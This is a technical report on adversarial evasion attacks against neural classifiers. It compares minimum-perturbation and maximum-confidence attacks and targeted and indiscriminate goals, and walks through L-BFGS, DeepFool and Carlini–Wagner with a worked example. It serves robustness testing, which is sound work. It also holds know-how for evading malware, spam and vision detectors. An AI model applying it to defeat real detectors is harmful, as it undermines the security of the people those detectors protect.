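# Minimum-perturbation and maximum-confidence adversarial attacks on neural classifiers, indiscriminate and targeted

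## Adversarial perturbations and what an attacker may want

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, emails or files, into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The change is called the perturbation, written δ, and in images it can be too faint for a person to notice. The attacker acts after training and changes only the input, not the classifier. The security literature calls these evasion attacks, as opposed to poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. Developers also run evasion attacks on their own classifiers, because accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on adversarial ones.

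### From an input to a label

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and researchers usually rescale the brightness of each from the file's 0–255 scale to a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network passes this list through its layers and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 and are treated as probabilities. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the list of logits for the input x, and C(x) for the label, which is the class with the highest probability.

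Suppose a network gives a picture of a 3 the logits 4.0 for "3", 2.5 for "7" and 0.1 for "8", with the other classes far behind. Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 80%, 18% and 2%. It preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label is always the class with the highest logit. The margin of class "3" is its own logit minus the highest of the others, here 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The network predicts a class when its margin is positive, so an attacker who wants an error must push the margin of the true class below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie, and it separates the regions of different labels. With ten classes, the region of "3" can border several others, and some of those borders lie much closer to a given picture than others.

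A detector with two classes needs only one score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) write this score as g(x) in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. A file is classified as malicious when g(x) is zero or more and as legitimate when it is negative, so the boundary is the set of files where g(x) = 0.

To cross a boundary efficiently, an attacker needs to know which pixels matter, and the gradient provides this information. The gradient of a score with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the score rises when that pixel brightens slightly and the others stay the same, and together the entries give the direction in which the score rises fastest. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find how the error depends on the network's weights, and then adjusts the weights. *The Limitations of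 Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explains how an attacker uses such gradients to adjust the input instead.

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that worked by counting keywords. Because the gradient was constant, their attack on the linear version kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next.

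A neural network's score is a nonlinear function of its input, so its gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it. Attackers usually take a small step and compute it again. In the same PDF experiments, a neural network looked much harder to evade than the linear classifiers, largely because the attack was weak. The network's score was almost flat around most of the malicious files, so the search stalled after a few steps. Adding a term that drew the files towards known legitimate ones let the search make progress again.

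### The size of a change and the valid range

"Small" needs a measure, and the literature uses four, each a norm of δ:

- ℓ0 counts the coordinates that change at all. Altering three pixels gives 3, however strongly each one changes.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes. Brightening one pixel by 0.5 and darkening another by 0.2 gives 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: square the changes, add them, take the root. Changes of 0.3 and 0.4 to two pixels give 0.5.
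- ℓ∞ is the largest single change. If one pixel moves by 0.1 and all the others by less, the result is 0.1.

The norms disagree about which of two perturbations is the smaller, as three changes to an MNIST picture show.

| Perturbation (brightness from 0 to 1) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
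| All 784 pixels by 0.1 each | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The single flipped pixel and the hundred faint changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but the flipped pixel's ℓ∞ norm is ten times as large. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1 would rule out the flipped pixel while allowing a faint change to every pixel in the picture.

The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. The survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) associates ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits with slight changes to every pixel, which look like blurring, and ℓ1 limits with strong changes to a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper. In one demonstration, Biggio and colleagues turned a "3" into a "7" under an ℓ1 limit of 5,000 grey levels, or about 19.6 on the 0–1 scale. That limit allows an attacker to flip about 20 pixels completely or to shift all 784 by about six grey levels each.

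Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances perfectly measures what people see. A norm can have a more direct meaning outside images. In the PDF experiments, the ℓ1 norm was the number of keywords added to the file, which at least roughly measures the attacker's work.

Published figures also depend on conventions that are easy to miss. Carlini and Wagner report distances on the 0–1 scale, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1.0, not 255. In colour images, they count a pixel once in ℓ0 if any of its three colour values changes, whereas the attack of Papernot and colleagues counts each changed value separately, up to three per pixel.

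Besides being limited in size, the perturbation must keep every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1, since a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter. Optimisation textbooks call this a box constraint because it confines the altered input to a box with one dimension per pixel. The limits can differ between coordinates. An attacker who may change only part of a picture fixes the other pixels by setting both of their limits to their original values. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues allowed keyword counts to increase but not decrease, because objects are easy to insert into a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file.

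Image files also restrict each pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this restriction while searching for a perturbation, then round the result. Their perturbations are so small that rounding can make an attack fail, and when it does, they repair the attack by changing one pixel value at a time.

### What the attacker can see

Everything above about gradients assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network itself, including its weights. This assumption is natural for someone testing their own classifier, and it is cautious because a real attacker will rarely know more. The computation a white-box attack requires is measured by the number of forward and backward passes through the network.

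An attacker with query (black-box) access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or only a label. Papernot and colleagues compare this attacker to a codebreaker who can choose messages and see them encrypted. The attacker cannot see the model's gradient, so they must estimate it from the outputs, use a method that doesn't need it, or train a substitute network and attack that. The attacker's effort is measured by the number of queries.

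Biggio and Roli describe an intermediate "gray-box" attacker, who knows the type of classifier and the form of its inputs but has neither the weights nor the training data. They also argue that even a black-box attacker knows something. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training pictures showed. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the features, because hiding dead code in a malicious program achieves nothing if the detector judges programs by running them. The attack taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), still divides evasion attacks into white-box and black-box.

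### Two independent choices

An attacker, or a tester simulating one, has to decide which errors count as success. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017), a study of a humanoid robot's vision system, illustrates the options with two examples. A known terrorist trying to evade a video surveillance system succeeds if the system mistakes them for anyone else. An impostor succeeds only if the system mistakes them for one specific user.

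The attacker must also decide whether to find the smallest perturbation that causes the error, or to fix a maximum size in advance and make the error as confident as possible. The first approach puts the altered input just across the decision boundary, while the second moves it deep into the wrong region. Either approach can work for either person. The terrorist might want the lightest disguise that defeats the camera, or might accept a disguise of a given size and want it to work by the widest possible margin. Minimum-perturbation and maximum-confidence attacks can each aim for any wrong label or only a chosen one, which gives four kinds of attack.

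Melis and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of error on a plane with three classes, blue, red and green. Both attacks start from the same blue point. The indiscriminate attack, which can cause any error, moves the point into the red region because red is the closest competing class. The targeted attack must move it toward green, the class the attacker has chosen. A circle around the starting point marks the budget, which is the same for both attacks.

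With only two classes, an attacker has no choice of target label, since each input has only one wrong label. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. In malware detection, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign programs flagged as malware.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

The terms "targeted" and "indiscriminate" are confusing when they describe the choice of label, because computer security already used them to describe which inputs are attacked. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) call an attack "targeted" when it concentrates on a single input or a small set, and "indiscriminate" when it covers a very broad class, such as any spam message that gets past a filter. They treat this as a sliding scale.

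Their examples come from SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from the messages it receives. In the indiscriminate attack, the attacker sends emails stuffed with an entire dictionary, and once the filter has trained on them it starts to block legitimate mail in general. In the targeted attack, the attacker guesses words from one particular legitimate email, say a competitor's order, and teaches the filter to block that one. (Both are poisoning attacks, but the vocabulary covers evasion too.)

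Later authors used the same words to describe which error the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner call an adversarial example targeted if it receives a label chosen in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Papernot and colleagues make a finer distinction. They use "targeted misclassification" for producing any input that gets the chosen label, even meaningless speckles, and "source/target misclassification" for altering an existing image so that it gets the chosen label. Carlini and Wagner's "targeted" corresponds to source/target misclassification.

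The same attack can be targeted in one sense and indiscriminate in the other. The terrorist who avoids recognition mounts a targeted attack in the older sense, because it concerns one particular face, and an indiscriminate attack in the newer sense, because any wrong name will do. Biggio and Roli avoid this ambiguity by reserving "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the choice of victims and using "error-specific" and "error-generic" for the choice of label. Melis and colleagues do the same.

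The rest of this report uses the newer sense, which is now common in work on neural networks. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an indiscriminate attack, also called untargeted or error-generic, succeeds with any wrong label.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on adversarial attacks predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli date its start to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. Starting with the words that had the largest weights kept the number of edits small.

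Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In early 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear PDF detector worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli now say it was wrong to conclude that nonlinear classifiers were safer, because the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for nonlinear ones.

Biggio and colleagues were security researchers who wanted to know whether detectors could withstand an intelligent opponent. Later in 2013 they replaced hand-made tricks with gradient-based attacks, which work on any classifier with a differentiable score. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always defeated linear PDF detectors. They fixed the number of changes and minimised the classifier's score, g(x), to produce the most confident error, because a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the decision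 boundary by slightly shifting the detection threshold.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what networks learn and had no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give an image a chosen label, while keeping the pixels in the valid range. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible changes to the objects or the background. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, yet they made a well-known image network label every photograph in a varied set "ostrich". They named such altered inputs "adversarial examples".

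Their digit experiments showed that adversarial perturbations have little in common with ordinary noise. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root-mean-square, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6) made one small network misclassify every training image. In the same network, random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds a harmful direction in 784 dimensions.

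## Choosing which optimisation problem to solve

Before running an attack, a tester has to state exactly what it should find. Each of the four kinds of attack is a different optimisation problem, and all of them use the margin. Write M(c, x) for the margin of class c at the input x, which is positive when the classifier predicts c. If y is the true class, t the chosen wrong class and ε the budget, the problems are:

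| | Any wrong label | Chosen label t |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | minimise ‖δ‖ subject to M(y, x + δ) ≤ 0 | minimise ‖δ‖ subject to M(t, x + δ) ≥ 0 |
| Most confident error | minimise M(y, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | maximise M(t, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |

A minimum-perturbation attack minimises the size of the change δ subject to a constraint on the margin, while a maximum-confidence attack optimises the margin subject to a limit on the size of δ. In every case, x + δ must stay within the valid range. Melis and colleagues wrote the indiscriminate and targeted maximum-confidence problems with a single margin function. The attacker minimises the margin of the true class in an indiscriminate attack and maximises the margin of the target class in a targeted one.

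The names vary between papers. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attack algorithms, uses "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget". *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) calls fixed-budget attacks "minimum-confidence". This means much the same as "maximum-confidence", because the confidence being minimised is the network's confidence in the true label.

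### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

Take a classifier with two input coordinates, x1 and x2, and three classes with these logits:

- f1 = 0
- f2 = −3x1 − 4x2 − 1
- f3 = x1 − 0.5

The attacker starts at the origin, where the logits are 0, −1 and −0.5. The classifier correctly predicts class 1 by a margin of 0.5 over the runner-up, class 3. We ignore the valid range to keep the arithmetic simple.

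To reach class 2, the attacker must raise f2 by 1, so that it ties with f1. A perturbation δ changes f2 by w·δ, where w = (−3, −4) is the weight vector. In ℓ2, f2 rises fastest in the direction of w, by 5 (the length of w) per unit moved, so class 2 is 1/5 = 0.2 away, at the point (−0.12, −0.16). The logit f3 rises by at most 1 per unit, so class 3 is 0.5 away, at (0.5, 0). Class 3 is the runner-up, yet it is two and a half times as far away as class 2, which has the lowest logit, because distance depends on how fast the attacker can close the gap as well as on its size.

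The distance to class 2 depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm measures the total change, so the smallest perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. Moving x2 gains 4 per unit, which puts class 2 at a distance of 1/4 = 0.25. In ℓ∞ only the largest single change counts, so it is best to move both coordinates by the same amount. That gains 3 + 4 = 7 per unit, and the distance is 1/7, or about 0.14.

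The numbers 5, 4 and 7 are dual norms of w, the largest values w·δ can take when δ has size 1. The distance to a linear boundary is the gap in logits divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

In the Purdue University lecture slides *Min-Distance Attacks*, Chan (2020) proves the ℓ∞ case in two steps. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ is at most the ℓ1 norm of w times the ℓ∞ norm of δ, so no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm below 1/7 can close a gap of 1. Moving every coordinate by 1/7 in the direction given by the sign of its weight closes the gap exactly. The resulting perturbation, (−1/7, −1/7), is therefore the smallest possible in ℓ∞, but its ℓ2 length of about 0.202 is slightly above the ℓ2 minimum.

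### Any wrong label means the nearest wrong class

Let D be the smallest perturbation that causes any error, and D(t) the smallest that produces label t. Then D equals the smallest D(t) over all wrong classes t.

To prove this, suppose that δ causes an error, so that some wrong class scores at least as high as y. Let t be the wrong class with the highest logit at x + δ. Then t scores at least as high as every other class, including y, so δ also satisfies the targeted constraint for t. Conversely, any δ that satisfies the targeted constraint for a wrong class t makes t score at least as high as y, and so satisfies the indiscriminate constraint. A perturbation therefore satisfies the indiscriminate constraint exactly when it satisfies the targeted constraint for at least one wrong class, so the smallest indiscriminate perturbation is the smallest of the targeted minima.

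The proof holds for any network and any norm. In the example, D is the smaller of 0.2 and 0.5. The argument also covers cases between indiscriminate and targeted attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defines the minimum distance over a set of inputs that count as adversarial, and a tester can choose that set to suit the application. If three wrong labels would be dangerous and the rest harmless, the relevant distance is the smallest of the distances to those three labels.

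The two problems can have the same answer and still differ in how hard they are to solve. Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, an earlier lecture in the same course, notes that when the logits are linear, the inputs that satisfy a targeted constraint form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The inputs that satisfy the indiscriminate constraint generally do not form a convex set. In the example, (−0.12, −0.16) lies on the boundary of class 2 and (0.5, 0) on the boundary of class 3, but the point halfway between them is well inside class 1. A search for any error can therefore head in a direction that does not lead to the best solution.

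Chan prints the indiscriminate constraint with a minimum over the other classes, but it should be a maximum. As printed, the constraint requires the true class to score at or below every other class, which would make the distance in the example about 0.80 instead of 0.2.

### Distance and budget give the same success rate

An attacker with budget ε can make the classifier mislabel an input exactly when D, the size of the smallest successful perturbation, is at most ε. In that case, an exact maximum-confidence solver will find an error at least as confident as the one that perturbation causes. If D > ε, no perturbation within the budget causes an error, so the classifier still labels the solver's best result correctly. The same reasoning applies to a chosen target t, with D(t) in place of D.

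The only exception is when D equals ε. The attacker can then at best make two logits equal, and the label depends on how the software breaks ties.

In ℓ2, the best margins in the example are:

| ℓ2 budget | Best margin for class 2 | Best margin for class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The best achievable margin for each class is zero when the budget equals the distance to that class, which is 0.2 for class 2 and 0.5 for class 3. With a budget of 0.4, the best indiscriminate attack moves the input to (−0.24, −0.32), where class 2 leads by 1.0, and no perturbation produces class 3. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can reach class 3, but with a margin of at most 0.1.

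Cinà and colleagues define an attack's success rate at ε as the share of inputs for which it finds an adversarial example within distance ε. An exact solver that minimises distance and one that maximises confidence within ε would therefore have the same success rate at every ε. The median distance, which papers on minimum-perturbation attacks often report, is the ε at which half the attacks succeed.

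Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this link to turn yes-or-no answers into distances. Their tool, Reluplex, takes a network, an input and a distance, and either proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance or produces one. They started with the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack found and repeatedly narrowed the range that could contain the true minimum until it was less than 0.001 wide.

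Such proofs take so much computation that only 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches on the normally trained version of the network finished, even though it had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In those 38, Carlini and Wagner's attack had found an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many individual cases across the experiments, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

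With practical solvers, the two approaches can disagree. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared ensembles of minimum-perturbation attacks with AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks that testers run at one fixed budget. They tested 13 classifiers that they had not used to design the ensembles, and allowed 12,000 passes per input. At the standard budgets, robust accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points lower under the ensembles than under AutoAttack in ℓ2 and 0.6 points lower in ℓ1, but 0.2 points higher in ℓ∞.

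The true robust accuracy doesn't depend on which problem the tester solves, so these differences reflect only how well each search worked, and the lower figure is more accurate. AutoAttack mixes the approaches. One of its four components, Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-perturbation attack, which counts as successful when the distance it finds is within the budget.

### Why the runner-up can be the wrong direction

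A natural indiscriminate attack follows the gradient to raise the highest wrong logit relative to the true one. At the origin of the example, that logit is f3, whose gradient is (1, 0). A step in this direction raises f3 and lowers f2, so class 3 remains the runner-up at every later step. With a budget of 0.4, the search ends at (0.4, 0), where class 1 still leads by 0.1. The attack fails, although it could have moved the input into class 2 with a margin of 1.0. Taking more or smaller steps makes no difference.

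A random starting point sometimes helps. The logit f2 is higher than f3 only where x1 + x2 is below −0.125, which is about 36% of the disc of radius 0.4. Searches that start there climb towards class 2 and succeed, while the others go to class 3 and fail. With two random starts, the chance that at least one search succeeds is about 59%.

The loss function matters too. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gives some weight to every wrong logit. Its gradient at the origin is roughly (−0.25, −0.75), which points towards class 2.

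Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, built a similar example with one input coordinate, in which two random starts succeed 75% of the time. They trace the problem to convexity. For a linear classifier, cross-entropy and the highest wrong logit minus the true one are both convex functions. The result can depend on the starting point when an attacker maximises a convex function inside a bounded region, because the function can have several peaks along the edge.

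In a test on one million random three-class linear classifiers, a margin-based search with two starting points found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Searching separately for each wrong class never failed, because any local maximum of the difference between two linear logits is also a global maximum. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks in general, whose logits are not linear.

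### Trading size against margin

Instead of fixing either the size or the margin, an attacker can put both into one objective. Cinà and colleagues treat this as the underlying problem: minimise both the size of the perturbation and a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong, knowing that one usually improves at the expense of the other. The penalised form combines them with a weight λ, and for a target t it is

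minimise ‖δ‖ − λ M(t, x + δ).

Chan states that with suitable settings of the budget and λ, the minimum-perturbation, maximum-confidence and penalised forms all give the same optimum. The example shows that this claim needs some care. For target class 2, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r achieves a margin of at most 5r − 1, so in the penalised form the attacker minimises r − λ(5r − 1). If λ is below 0.2, the best choice is to change nothing. If λ is above 0.2, a longer perturbation is always better, so there is no optimum. If λ is 0.2, all lengths are equally good.

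Squaring the norm fixes the optimisation problem for the targeted attack. The attacker then minimises r² − λ(5r − 1), and the best length is r = 2.5λ. Setting λ = 0.08 gives the minimum perturbation of 0.2, and λ = 0.16 gives the best attack at budget 0.4.

The repair doesn't work for indiscriminate attacks, even with this linear classifier. At λ = 0.08, the best solution is now a step of length 0.04 towards class 3, which causes no error. When λ passes 1/12, the best length jumps from about 0.042 to about 0.208, so no value of λ gives the true minimum of 0.2.

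Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids both difficulties by ending the reward once the error has occurred. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, the attack minimises the distance plus a constant c times the shortfall, which is the amount by which the target logit is below the highest other logit, or zero if it isn't below. In the example, any c above 0.2 gives the exact minimum for class 2, and any c above 1 gives it for class 3. The attacker doesn't know these thresholds in advance, so the attack also has to search for c.

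### Whether adversarial examples should be minimal

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal changes suited the original purpose of studying how sensitive networks are. Someone testing security should assume that an attacker who can change an input by up to a certain amount will use that freedom to make the classifier as confident as possible in its wrong answer.

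If the tester only counts errors, the choice between the two problems makes no difference. An attack with budget ε can succeed on an input when the smallest perturbation that causes an error is at most ε, however confident the error might become. Antoniou and colleagues write the fixed-budget problem with a loss of 1 for any error and 0 for a correct label. Because that loss jumps from 0 to 1, the attacker replaces it with a smoother one, such as the margin, to guide the search.

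Confidence matters when the classifier or the input may change between the attack and its use. In the example, classes 1 and 2 tie at a distance of 0.2, so the defender can restore the right label by raising f1 by 0.01. At 0.4, the defender would have to raise f1 by more than 1.0. The altered input also lies 0.2 inside class 2, so any further disturbance smaller than 0.2, such as from rounding or a camera, leaves it misclassified. Confident examples are also more likely to fool networks other than the one used to make them.

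In robot-vision experiments, Melis and colleagues added a rule that rejected inputs lying far from the training data. Biggio and Roli report that the rule helped only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the features the network computed from an altered image became indistinguishable from those of the target class, so the rule could not detect the attack. A tester who stopped at the first wrong label would have missed this weakness.

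A minimum-perturbation attack can find it, however, if the tester defines success more strictly. The proof linking distance to budget holds for any definition of success, including "wrong and not rejected" or "wrong by a margin of at least κ". In the example, the smallest perturbation that gives class 2 a margin of κ has length (1 + κ)/5. For κ = 1 this is 0.4, and the attack finds the same point as the maximum-confidence attack with budget 0.4. Biggio and Roli's objection is really to a weak definition of success, which a tester can strengthen while still measuring minimum distances.

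They also argue that minimal perturbations only provide guarantees against an average level of change, whereas maximum-confidence attacks at a series of budgets show how far performance falls at each one. This is a fair criticism of reporting only the mean distance. Two inputs with distances of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as two at 0.5, yet at a budget of 0.3 an attacker can flip one of the first pair and neither of the second. However, a tester who records the distance for every input can count how many fall below any budget, and so get the whole robustness curve from one set of runs.

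Scionis and colleagues, a group that includes Biggio and Roli, now recommend this. They use minimum-perturbation attacks because classifiers can rank differently at different perturbation budgets. Their measure counts only whether the label is wrong, so it doesn't affect the earlier point about confidence.

Neither result is a guarantee when the solver is a heuristic. A minimum-perturbation attack may find a distance larger than the true minimum, and a maximum-confidence attack may miss an error. Both mistakes make the classifier look safer than it is. A guarantee requires a proof, such as one from Reluplex.

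Margins also have no fixed scale. Multiplying every logit in the example by ten raises the best margin at budget 0.4 from 1.0 to 10 but leaves the labels and distances unchanged. A larger margin under attack therefore doesn't show that a network is easier to fool. Distances and success rates don't depend on the logits' scale, although Antoniou and colleagues warn that rescaling can still hamper the gradient search used to measure them.

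### Matching the problem to the purpose

A maximum-confidence attack suits a tester who already has a perturbation budget, perhaps because a specification sets one or the attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. It also suits cases where the altered input must keep fooling the classifier after the classifier or the input changes slightly. Gowal and colleagues note that the search can stop at the first error if the tester only needs to know whether one exists. Each run covers a single budget, so a full curve across budgets requires many runs.

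When no budget has been agreed, a minimum-perturbation attack is more informative than a maximum-confidence one. It gives a distance for each input, in units with a meaning outside the network, such as grey levels or added keywords. The tester can choose a budget afterwards, or report results for several, without rerunning the attack.

The choice between the indiscriminate and targeted problems depends on which errors are harmful. If any error is unacceptable, the tester needs the indiscriminate problem, because failing to reach one target is little evidence about the others. In the example, someone who tried only class 3 with a budget of 0.4 would conclude that the input was safe, although class 2 is well within that budget. If only class 3 were harmful, the indiscriminate distance of 0.2 would overstate the threat, because the attacker would need 0.5. A successful targeted attack proves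 that the harmful error is possible, and the size of its perturbation is an upper limit on the smallest change that causes any error.

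## Finding the smallest perturbation with penalties and linear approximations

The predicted label alone does not indicate which direction to search. In the three-class example, the classifier assigns class 1 to every point less than 0.2 from the origin, so a step of 0.1 from the origin leaves the label unchanged whether it goes towards class 2 or away from it. The label is a step function of the input, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, where it is undefined. Cinà and colleagues note that gradient descent cannot directly handle a constraint on the label.

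Replacing the label with a margin or a loss restores a slope for the search to follow, but the search may still miss the smallest perturbation. A network's boundaries curve, so the region labelled "7" may bulge towards a given picture of a "3" in several places, at different distances. Once the search has reached one bulge, the slope there doesn't indicate whether another is nearer. The L-BFGS attack, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack each supply a slope in a different way, but none is guaranteed to find the nearest bulge.

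### A price on size: the L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues moved the constraint into the objective. For a chosen label t, they minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

while keeping every pixel in the valid range. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the target's probability, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in t. The constant c is the price of each unit of change. The attack then runs as follows:

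1. Fix a value of c.
2. Minimise the objective with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates curvature from recent gradients and so aims its steps better than plain gradient descent. A version of it handles limits on each pixel.
3. Check the label. If it is t, raise c to make change more expensive. If it isn't, lower c.
4. Repeat, and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeded.

When class 2 is the target in the example and c is above about 4.26, the penalty for changing the input exceeds the gain, so the best δ is zero. For c between 3.16 and 4.26, the best δ moves the input, but not as far as the boundary. Just below 3.16, the input crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.2003, and smaller values of c move it further than necessary. The tester therefore wants the largest c for which the attack still succeeds. The paper specifies the smallest, which looks like a slip, since c multiplies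 the size of the perturbation.

Szegedy and colleagues state that the method is exact for a convex loss but approximate for a neural network. The loss in the example is convex, yet the perturbation found is slightly longer than the true minimum of 0.2. Cross-entropy also decreases when the score of class 3 falls, which is irrelevant to the tie between classes 1 and 2, and this bends the path slightly.

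### Stepping to the nearest linear boundary: DeepFool

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to each decision boundary can be computed directly, without a search. It is the difference between two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current point at each step.

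Let y be the original label and f_k the logit of class k. At the current point, DeepFool computes two quantities for every other class k:

- the gap, f′_k = f_k − f_y
- the gradient of that gap, w′_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_y

The estimated distance to class k is |f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest estimate and adds

r = (|f′_l| / ‖w′_l‖₂²) · w′_l

to the input, which would land exactly on that boundary if the network were linear. It then recomputes everything at the new point and repeats until the label changes. At the end it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, to carry the input across the boundary.

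The example is linear, so the estimates at the origin are the exact distances, and DeepFool reaches the nearest point of class 2 in one step. The final multiplication gives a perturbation of length 0.204. DeepFool divides each gap by its slope, so it avoids the mistake of just raising the highest wrong logit.

Curvature can make the steps too short or too long. Suppose the input is a single number and the margin of the true class is e^(−x) − 0.5, which reaches zero at x = 0.693. Starting from 0, DeepFool moves to 0.5, then 0.676, then 0.693. Each step ends slightly short of the boundary, so DeepFool needs the extra 2% to cross it. Suppose instead that the margin is 1 − x² and the search starts at x = 0.5. The boundary is 0.5 away, at x = 1, but the linear estimate of the distance is 0.75. DeepFool lands at 1.25, where the label has changed, and stops without searching for a closer point.

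Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool a greedy procedure and do not guarantee that it converges to the smallest perturbation. With two classes, it is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. For other norms, DeepFool replaces the length of w′ with the corresponding dual norm and adjusts the step to match. The published algorithm does not keep pixels in the valid range, so a tester has to clip the result and check the label again.

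DeepFool is by design an indiscriminate attack, since at every step it goes to whichever boundary looks nearest. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack code, says that it cannot be used with a chosen target. That is true of the original algorithm, but the change required is small. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) gives a targeted version that drops the choice of the nearest class and always uses the target's gap and gradient:

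r = (|f′_t| / ‖w′_t‖₂²) · w′_t

In the example, with class 3 as the target, this update goes straight to (0.5, 0). However, it compares the target only with the original class. In a linear classifier, if another class scores higher at the point where those two tie, the next step has length zero and the search stalls.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty and rebuilt its parts one at a time. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

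‖δ‖₂² + c · max(−M(t, x + δ), 0)

where M(t, x + δ) is the target's margin. The second term is the target's shortfall in logits, which is zero once the target leads. Here c multiplies the loss, not the size, so a larger c now pushes harder for the error.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST cases. For randomly chosen targets, the logit shortfall always succeeded, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with a larger mean distance of 4.35. A loss that compared probabilities instead of logits succeeded in only 44% of cases.

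Carlini and Wagner explain the differences between loss functions by the behaviour of c, the weight on the loss relative to the perturbation's size. Close to the original image, the target's probability is almost flat, so the search moves only if c is enormous. Near the boundary the probability rises steeply, and the same c then makes the loss far outweigh the size term. For one loss they measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Logits change almost linearly between the two, so one value of c can work for the whole search. The explanation fits losses built on raw probabilities better than it fits cross-entropy, whose logarithm keeps the slope steep while the target's probability is low. Cross-entropy's more obvious fault is that it keeps rewarding confidence after the label has changed.

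**The valid range.** Instead of searching over pixels, the attack searches over a new variable u, with one entry per pixel, and sets

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(u_i) + 1).

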